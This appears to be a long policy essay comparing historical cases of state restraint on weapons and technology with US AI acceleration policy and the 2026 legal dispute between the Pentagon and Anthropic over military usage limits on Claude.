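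Oppenheimer lost his security clearance at least partly because of the advice. In 1954 a government board voted 2–1 to revoke it and the AEC upheld the decision 4–1, citing "defects of character", as McMillan (2018) recounts in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. That phrase doesn't refer to the hydrogen bomb, but the hearing covered it. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which a lawyer got him to concede that he had signed a statement opposing the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

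### The nuclear test moratorium

Eisenhower was interested in a pause in nuclear testing partly because it would make the United States look good. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot" when everybody seemed to think Americans were warmongers. According to the National Security Archive, he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, and nothing came of the idea until 1958, when his science advisers developed a serious case for a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing late that year while they negotiated a permanent treaty.

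The talks stalled over inspection, though the pause continued without it. Soviet leaders feared that foreign inspectors would discover how few nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department wanted to resume nuclear testing. They thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy had promised to exhaust diplomacy first, and he kept the moratorium in place for seven months over their objections. In case the moratorium failed, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission on 8 August for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*.

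The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again. The White House (1961) called this "atomic blackmail" and expressed confidence in the size of the American stockpile. Soviet tests began on 1 September, and one in October had an estimated yield of fifty megatons. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes his complaint that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

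The Pentagon had good reason to distrust the moratorium. The United States had gone almost three years without a test, and when the pause ended, the Soviet Union had a large series ready while the United States could manage only a small underground blast at first. It is less clear that the pause did harm, since Soviet testing had stopped for the same period and the White House did not think the US stockpile had become inadequate. Still, the experience changed what officials would accept. In October, Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's new chairman, opposed any return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", as the Office of the Historian's *October 1961* notes.

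Public fear of radioactive fallout helped to force new negotiations, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear testing again, but only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, so they could continue underground.

### Biological weapons

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is the clearest case of unilateral restraint by a state. Members of Congress had pressed him to clarify American policy, but his own defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also requested a review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended that Nixon approve a study, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

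On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced the use of all biological weapons and limited American research to defence, arguing that such weapons had massive and unpredictable effects. *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), a Virtual Biosecurity Center case study, finds that international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors all contributed, so his stated reason is probably not the whole explanation.

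Military doctrine had treated the American biological stockpile as a way to deter a biological attack or retaliate against one. Nixon gave up the stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. But he kept a chemical arsenal to deter others and to retaliate if deterrence failed, as set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian), the order that put his policy into effect.

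The Soviet Union did not follow Nixon in giving up biological weapons. It joined the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly expanded its programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted twenty years later. For two decades, the United States therefore lacked a weapon that its main rival was building in quantity. This was dangerous, but it didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

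### The supersonic airliner

The supersonic transport (SST) was a passenger jet that Boeing was developing with federal money. Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144, and both were likely to reach the market before Boeing's jet. Supporters of the SST cared about prestige. They also said that winning would create up to 50,000 jobs and that losing would send a fortune in airline orders overseas, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*.

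Opponents of the supersonic transport objected to its rising cost, its noise, and possible damage to the ozone layer and the climate. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the dispute, opens with an angry supporter comparing opponents' "scare techniques" to those used against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

Congress decided against the plane, despite the president's wishes. The House voted it down 215–204, as *Senate Defeats SST* reported. On 24 March 1971 the Senate refused by 51 votes to 46 to restore $134 million for two prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971). Time's *How the SST Died* reported that Nixon had telephoned a wavering senator to plead for support and that his vice-president stood ready to break a tie. When the administration tried to revive the project in May, it lost by a wider margin, 58–37, according to The Press' *S.S.T.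 Vote* (1971).

Supporters of the American SST were right that its foreign rivals were ahead, but they overestimated what those rivals would gain. Although passengers had always moved to faster aircraft, almost every airline in the world rejected Concorde as uneconomical after Britain and France had spent at least $3.5 billion on it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*. The Tu-144 did worse. Ending the American project led to 7,500 layoffs during an aerospace recession, according to HistoryLink, but the country lost no market worth having. This makes the SST a poor precedent for AI, because few people in Washington or Beijing think a lead in AI is worth so little.

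### Why a private lab is a different case

In all four cases the state owned the programme or paid for it. Truman overruled his own advisers, and the AEC already controlled the laboratories and materials it needed to carry out his order. Boeing was a private company, but it wanted to build the airliner, and Congress slowed the project by refusing to fund it. No government in these cases had to decide whether to let a private firm slow its own research. Current proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" also refer to a programme that the government ran from the start.

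A government that wants a private lab to go faster has to persuade, pay or compel it, which is harder than approving a budget for its own agency. But the government may not need that particular lab. Truman could pursue the hydrogen bomb without Oppenheimer because Edward Teller and other physicists were eager to do the work. If one AI company insisted on human approval of each research step, officials could turn to an American competitor that didn't.

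The AEC's memorandum warned that an all-out programme would need scientists' support, and that they might withhold it if they didn't understand and accept the policy. A government could face the same problem with an AI lab whose researchers want to slow down, but Truman went ahead in 1950 despite the warning.

The nature of the weapons also made restraint easier to accept. Neither biological weapons nor the hydrogen bomb, as its designers then conceived it, had a peaceful use, so no civilian industry lost income when they were given up. American leaders could also rely on a nuclear arsenal if the rival cheated. By contrast, an AI lab that slows down may lose customers, and a nuclear arsenal may not protect a country that is far behind in superintelligence.

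Cheating would also be harder to detect. Fermi and Rabi could expect to detect a Soviet test explosion from a distance, but no distant instrument would show that a Chinese lab had stopped asking people to approve its experiments. Even with detectable tests, the moratorium lasted only until one side broke it. Kennedy resisted his generals for seven months, then gave up the pause within a week of the first Soviet explosion. In the test case, the Chinese labs have already dropped human approval, so an American president would start in the position Kennedy faced in September 1961.

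## American calls to accelerate: the Manhattan Project proposal and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Between November 2024 and November 2025, American officials tried to speed up AI by urging companies on, offering them money and other help, and repealing rules that got in the way. They don't control the AI labs as Truman controlled the bomb laboratories. Only one of their proposals would have paid labs to reach a goal sooner, and it needed congressional approval.

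### The Manhattan Project proposal

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The Commission can recommend laws but can't make them. In November 2024, all 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains 32 recommendations. The first of the ten it marks as most important is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

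They defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking and that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first standard but not the second, which would matter if the government had to decide whether a lab had delivered what it was paid for.

As part of the proposal, the commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with money to advance the policy "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They also recommended that Congress direct the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses for urgent orders. A supplier has to fill DX-rated orders before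 its other orders, so the project could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

The DX rating is the only part of the proposal that would bind a company against its will, and it would mostly bind the labs' suppliers. It might apply to a lab if the government placed a rated order for a model or for computing time, but the commissioners didn't suggest that. They also attached no safety conditions to the funding.

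Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) the following February that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The labs would therefore stay private, unlike in designs for a single project under state command, and a lab could turn the contract down. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies.

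A contract could still put a careful lab under pressure. If the government paid by milestone, such as a model passing a test by a set date, every day of human review would bring the lab closer to missing a payment. If the lab refused those terms, the money and the first claim on chips might go to a competitor.

Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that there were risks to confront along the way, but that it was better for the American government to have the technology than the Chinese government. He addressed who should own AGI but not whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic to regulations" and worried more that the country would be complacent while China surged ahead.

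### The evidence that China was racing

The report's technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes China as investing heavily but mostly trailing. The Commission found that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processor chips. Industry insiders had estimated that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had said two years.

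In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and by one estimate it had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. By June 2024 some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. The chapter also describes Chinese military purchases of AI for drones and surveillance. All this is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but it doesn't show that its government had decided to build AGI.

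The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections that recommend racing to build it. Yet the commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, only a little more than market forecasters later expected without a revolutionary breakthrough.

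Lovely also doubted that the Commission understood the technology. Its staff had written about "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and had described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes don't affect the argument about China, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the chapter. More seriously, Lovely drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

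Lovely left open the possibility that China was racing. The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in a reply that Lovely reprinted, which passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. People there expected to let the Americans take the risks and then catch up cheaply. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a single trip, but it is more direct than what the Commission offered on Chinese intentions.

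Gwern also asked what the United States would do with AGI if it got there a year before China, which the recommendation does not address. The United States could sabotage China's projects, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until China had its own AGI.

In defence, Kuiken argued that the United States should expect China to surprise it and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to announce that they had underestimated China's progress. Kuiken was right about the speed, since the Chinese company DeepSeek's models startled Washington a few months later. But a company can be close behind without its government racing to build AGI. Planning for the worst case can also backfire if the rival responds to the plan, and a public American race for AGI could affect Beijing much as Truman's announcement affected Moscow.

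The USCC's later staff paper, *Two Loops* (2026), argues that China is pursuing a different strategy, combining open models with data from its huge manufacturing base. Because open models need less computing power to use, Chinese companies can keep collecting industrial data even without the best chips. If China's advantage lies there, it isn't obvious how dropping human review of its research would help an American lab counter it.

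### The January 2025 order

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden's order, from October 2023, had required companies developing the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government, but had not limited how fast they could work.

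Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity, competitiveness and national security. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Until those changes were made, agencies were to grant every exemption they could. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI, and a group of White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

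All of these instructions are addressed to officials. AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. After the order, a lab was still free to require a person to approve every research step, but it no longer had to report its safety test results to the government.

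### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on schedule on 23 July, under the title "Winning the Race". It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports that the plan contains more than 100 policy directives to federal agencies. The directives fall under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

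In the introduction, the three advisers declare that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. They write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards, and they want other countries to build on American chips, models and applications. This race is slightly different from the Commission's, and the advisers never mention AGI. A lab that spent an extra month checking its research would do little harm to their goal if its existing models were selling well.

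In the plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large organizations and in fields such as healthcare. They propose a "try-first" culture, with places where companies can test AI tools quickly, and faster adoption by the armed forces. On this reading, hospital managers and generals need to speed up more than AI researchers do.

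The AI Action Plan applies more directly to the labs where it says that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and has to innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". An official could quote either statement against a lab whose slowdown let a Chinese model take the lead. But neither comes with an instruction to a company, a deadline or a penalty.

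#### What it does about regulation

Under the first pillar, the White House asks businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office works with agencies to revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, reviews investigations it began under Biden to make sure they don't "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies that give out discretionary AI funding consider a state's AI laws and limit the money where those laws might make it less effective. The AI Action Plan adds that Washington shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't restrict innovation too much, but it doesn't specify which laws those are.

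Under this part of the plan, state governments could lose money for being too cautious, but companies face no similar threat. In the passage on open models, the advisers write that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". They were discussing release, not research, but the principle fits poorly with ordering a developer to speed up.

#### What it offers the labs

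The second pillar promises quicker environmental permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, and more electricity. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. One speeds up data-centre construction, another promotes exports of American AI, and the third requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy and ideological neutrality. The third order makes government purchases depend on a model's output, not on how quickly its developer works.

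One proposal could even slow a lab down. It would have the Defense Department seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. A lab that rents computers from those companies might then have to wait behind the military.

#### Evaluation, interpretability and control

The advisers concede that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they ask DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to launch a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. They also ask several agencies to organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses. Their reason is that military commanders can't rely on an unpredictable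 system when lives are at stake.

The AI Action Plan gives testing a larger role. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to work "in partnership with frontier AI developers" to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan argues that dangers in American models preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. It also tells agencies to develop better evaluation methods, prepare for AI failures and help labs protect their technology from spies and disloyal employees.

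These passages are useful but limited for a lab that wants to slow down. Better interpretability could make human checking quicker and more reliable, and better security would protect the lead that a lab would use up by slowing down. But the plan does not require a lab to pass a test before it trains or releases a model, and it doesn't discuss AI systems that do AI research or how much of that research people should approve. The plan also gives the control programme no budget, so the programme's value depends on what agencies later spend on it.

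### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The comparison makes the order easy to confuse with the Commission's proposal from a year earlier.

The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI for science. Trump told the Energy Department to link the supercomputers at its national laboratories with the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers are to train models on that data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of scientific work, in some cases with robotic laboratories. The subjects include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials, quantum science and semiconductors. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show a first working version of the system on at least one.

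The order resembles the Manhattan Project partly in its institutions. The Energy Department runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which the wartime project founded, and the government directs the work and sets the deadlines. But those deadlines bind the energy secretary, and AI companies take part by agreement. In December 2025 the department announced such agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The order doesn't set AGI as a goal, grant agencies the special contracting authority that the Commission wanted, or give AI supplies priority. Its spending depends on money that Congress has yet to provide.

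The Mission does give labs a reason to build better research agents, because the government wants to use them. It also shows that the government welcomes automated research in sciences other than AI, although using an agent to look for new battery materials is different from letting it design its own successor. The two are closest in semiconductor research, since better chips would also speed up AI research.

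### Who sets the pace

None of the four documents orders a lab to do research faster.

| Document | Rhetoric | Money and other help | Deregulation | Binding order to a lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, November 2024 | Race to AGI | Contracts tied to pace; first claim on supplies | None | None proposed directly, though rated orders could reach a lab |
| January 2025 order | Global dominance | None | Review of everything done under Biden's order | None |
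| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning the race | Land, permits, research programmes | Federal rules under review; pressure on states | None |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Comparison to the Manhattan Project | Federal data and computing, through agreements | None | None |

The Commission's proposal came closest to paying labs for speed. Its contracts would have served a goal that explicitly included "racing", with funding to match the pace that goal required. The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission offer help that a slow lab could accept as easily as a fast one. For example, a lab that requires people to approve experiments can still keep its permit for a new data centre on federal land.

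Deregulation leaves the pace to the companies too, but it puts careful labs at a disadvantage. If the government removes a rule that delayed every lab by a month, less careful labs can use the extra month for research, and a careful lab must match them or fall behind. Axios (2025) described the Action Plan as giving industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants", which fits the plan's text well.

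Help with infrastructure can also unintentionally increase the speed a lab gives up for human oversight. Suppose a research step takes nine days of computing and one day of human review, and the two can't overlap. Dropping the review cuts the step from ten days to nine, which makes the lab about 11% faster. If new data centres cut the computing to three days, dropping the review cuts the step from four days to three, which makes the lab about 33% faster. A lab that keeps the review still benefits from the data centres, since its steps take four days instead of ten. But it would give up more speed for the same amount of checking, and a rival that skipped the checking would pull away more quickly.

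The lack of an order doesn't show that the government would accept a slowdown. When officials wrote these documents in 2024 and 2025, no frontier lab had postponed a major training run to let safety work catch up, so the officials had no reason to say how they would respond if a lab did.

### Room for safety work, and the price of caution

Some supporters of AI safety liked much of the Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, said the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness was "at the heart" of the plan. It identified six areas where it thought the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk while keeping America's lead, and it saw many of the provisions as part of a growing bipartisan consensus. It was more worried that the funding penalties for states could turn AI policy into a partisan fight.

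Other critics rejected the plan altogether. Good Morning America quoted a statement in which one group called the administration's agenda "reckless" and accused it of putting corporate profits before public safety. The group expected companies to release untested products. The plan leaves labs free to do that under federal law, but it also lets them test for as long as they like.

The way officials talk about caution is the stronger reason to think the documents discourage it. In the Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio call Biden's AI measures "dangerous" and quote Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. Trump used the same word in December 2025, when the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claimed that Biden had tried to "paralyze this industry". Biden's order had mostly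 asked large developers for information. A rule requiring human approval of AI research would restrict developers more, so a chief executive who wants one can expect harsher criticism.

Slowing down might also cost a company money. The law firm Steptoe told companies that their ability to advance American competitiveness would be a "skeleton key" to federal support and favourable regulatory changes. The plan contains no such test, so this is the firm's forecast of how officials would behave. But a company that believed the forecast would have a reason to avoid looking slow, even if no official ever raised the subject.

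The effect of this rhetoric on labs is hard to measure because companies already had commercial reasons to move fast. The documents had a more visible effect on labs that wanted to slow down together. The Action Plan criticizes international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and tells American diplomats to argue for rules that promote innovation. It also asks the FTC to drop legal theories that burden AI companies, but it doesn't offer rival labs antitrust relief for a joint slowdown.

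## Legal powers to compel a lab, and their use against Anthropic

None of those documents orders a lab to do anything, so a president who wanted to force labs to move faster would need authority from existing law. The obvious sources are the Defense Production Act, the rules on supply-chain risk and the government's power as a customer. In early 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with the first and used the other two against it, in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

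### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has to keep renewing most of it. The Mercatus Center notes that the act's declared purpose is to make sure American industry can produce and supply enough for national defence.

The power to compel is in Title I of the act. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains in Lawfare that Title I grants two powers. The first, "queue-jumping", is the power behind the DX rating that the USCC wanted for AI supplies, and it could also put the military ahead of a lab's other customers. The second, allocation, lets the president direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. The law firm Jones Walker describes the allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War.

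A priority order can reach a model that a lab already sells, and perhaps its successor, but has little effect on how the lab does research. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, or for one that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Most of a lab's experiments are work it does for itself. A company that can't meet the requested date has to offer the earliest date it can meet. The Commerce Department can override some of these grounds for refusal, though.

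The power to allocate resources comes closer to countering a lab's slowdown. Under the same rules, the department can direct a company to move its facilities from one use to another. The government could assign part of a lab's computing power to a defence project, or conceivably to a competitor that works faster. That might speed up American AI research without making the lab itself less careful.

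Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier lab, but its chief executive would take the risk of prison seriously. A lab could challenge an order in federal court by arguing that it went beyond the act or violated the Constitution.

Title III of the act, which covers financing, contains no comparable threat. According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, the president can use loans and other incentives to increase production of critical goods. The government could help pay for chips or data centres and ask for faster work in return, but a lab could refuse the money.

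The act also authorizes voluntary agreements between the government and industry, and companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. A president who thought a joint slowdown served national defence might be able to use the DPA to give participating labs this antitrust defence, although that would be an odd use of a law meant to increase production.

The government can also use the act to demand reports and records and to inspect a company's premises. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on this power for its reporting requirements, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Trump revoked the order, but the power remains. A lab can contest a demand for information in court. Complying with one wouldn't speed up the lab's research, but it could show officials how often its machines sit idle while people check results, which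 they would need to know before writing a sensible order about the pace of research.

### Supply-chain-risk designations

Two federal laws let an agency designate a company a supply-chain risk and keep the company's products out of its systems. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second, passed in 2018, also covers civilian agencies.

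| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What an agency can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Written findings it must make | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
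| Warning to the company | None required by the law itself | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Neither law lets an agency order a supplier to do anything. Both define the risk as sabotage, malicious functions and other tampering with a product. Slow research fits neither definition well, because a lab that delivers a model six months late hasn't tampered with it.

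### Contract terms

The government can choose its suppliers, negotiate terms and cancel contracts much as other customers do. Anthropic accepts this, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the case isn't about forcing the Pentagon to do business with the company.

The easiest way for the government to influence the pace of research is through a contract, because a contract can set deadlines, but the lab has to sign it first. A lab that misses a deadline may lose money or the contract. A lab can sue if the government breaks the contract, or if the government bars it from competing for future contracts without following the required procedures, which normally include notice and a chance to respond.

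The government used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. These controls can keep a finished model from customers, but they can't speed up development of the next one.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to do it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

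Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had neither authorized nor prohibited it, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had declined to authorize seizure.

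No act of Congress directs the president to set the pace of AI research. A presidential order to work faster, without a statute behind it, would therefore have an uncertain legal basis at best, and government lawyers would try to justify it under the DPA. The steel case also involved a much simpler demand. Truman wanted the mills to keep making a product they already knew how to make, and anyone could measure the output by weighing it.

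If the government ordered a lab to retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain tasks, the lab could argue on free-speech grounds that the model's values express its developers' views and that the state can't make the lab express different ones. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a social-media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Courts haven't settled whether training a model deserves the same protection. The argument is weaker against an order to skip human approval of experiments, because that order changes a laboratory procedure and doesn't require the company or its model to express anything.

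The other problem is retaliation, because the government can't punish a company for criticizing it in public. This protects a lab's right to campaign for a slowdown, but not to carry one out.

### The two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The main source for the history of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

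Military users already had more freedom than ordinary customers. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement). These two "red lines" existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

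In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policy already covered both, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

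Both arguments have some force. A military can't easily plan around a supplier's view of which lawful missions are acceptable. But "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress hasn't yet legislated, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon does about how reliable Claude is.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

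The two threats are hard to reconcile, because using the DPA would have required Hegseth to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts thought this use of the DPA would be unprecedented and might end up in court. Still, the DPA threat concerned something the act plausibly covers, since Anthropic already sold Claude to the military and the dispute was over the terms.

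Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for this ban.

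By then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the DPA, according to a second Lawfare analysis. So the government threatened to use the power that comes closest to compulsion but did not use it.

Hours after the announcement, OpenAI agreed to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but that critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. In an internal memo that leaked soon after, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

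Many agencies obeyed Trump within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons production ordered a stop to work involving the company. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

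The formal letter of designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." Michael was the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the designation. It's hard to believe that he regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur when he sent that email.

### Two courts, two answers

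Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each supply-chain law has its own route for review (Mayer Brown, 2026). Judge Lin, in California, heard the challenge to the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the 2018 law.

Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in the supply of AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported. The Pentagon reviewed its own decision and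 upheld it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once it was running on military systems. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new one before using it.

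Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer agreed that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

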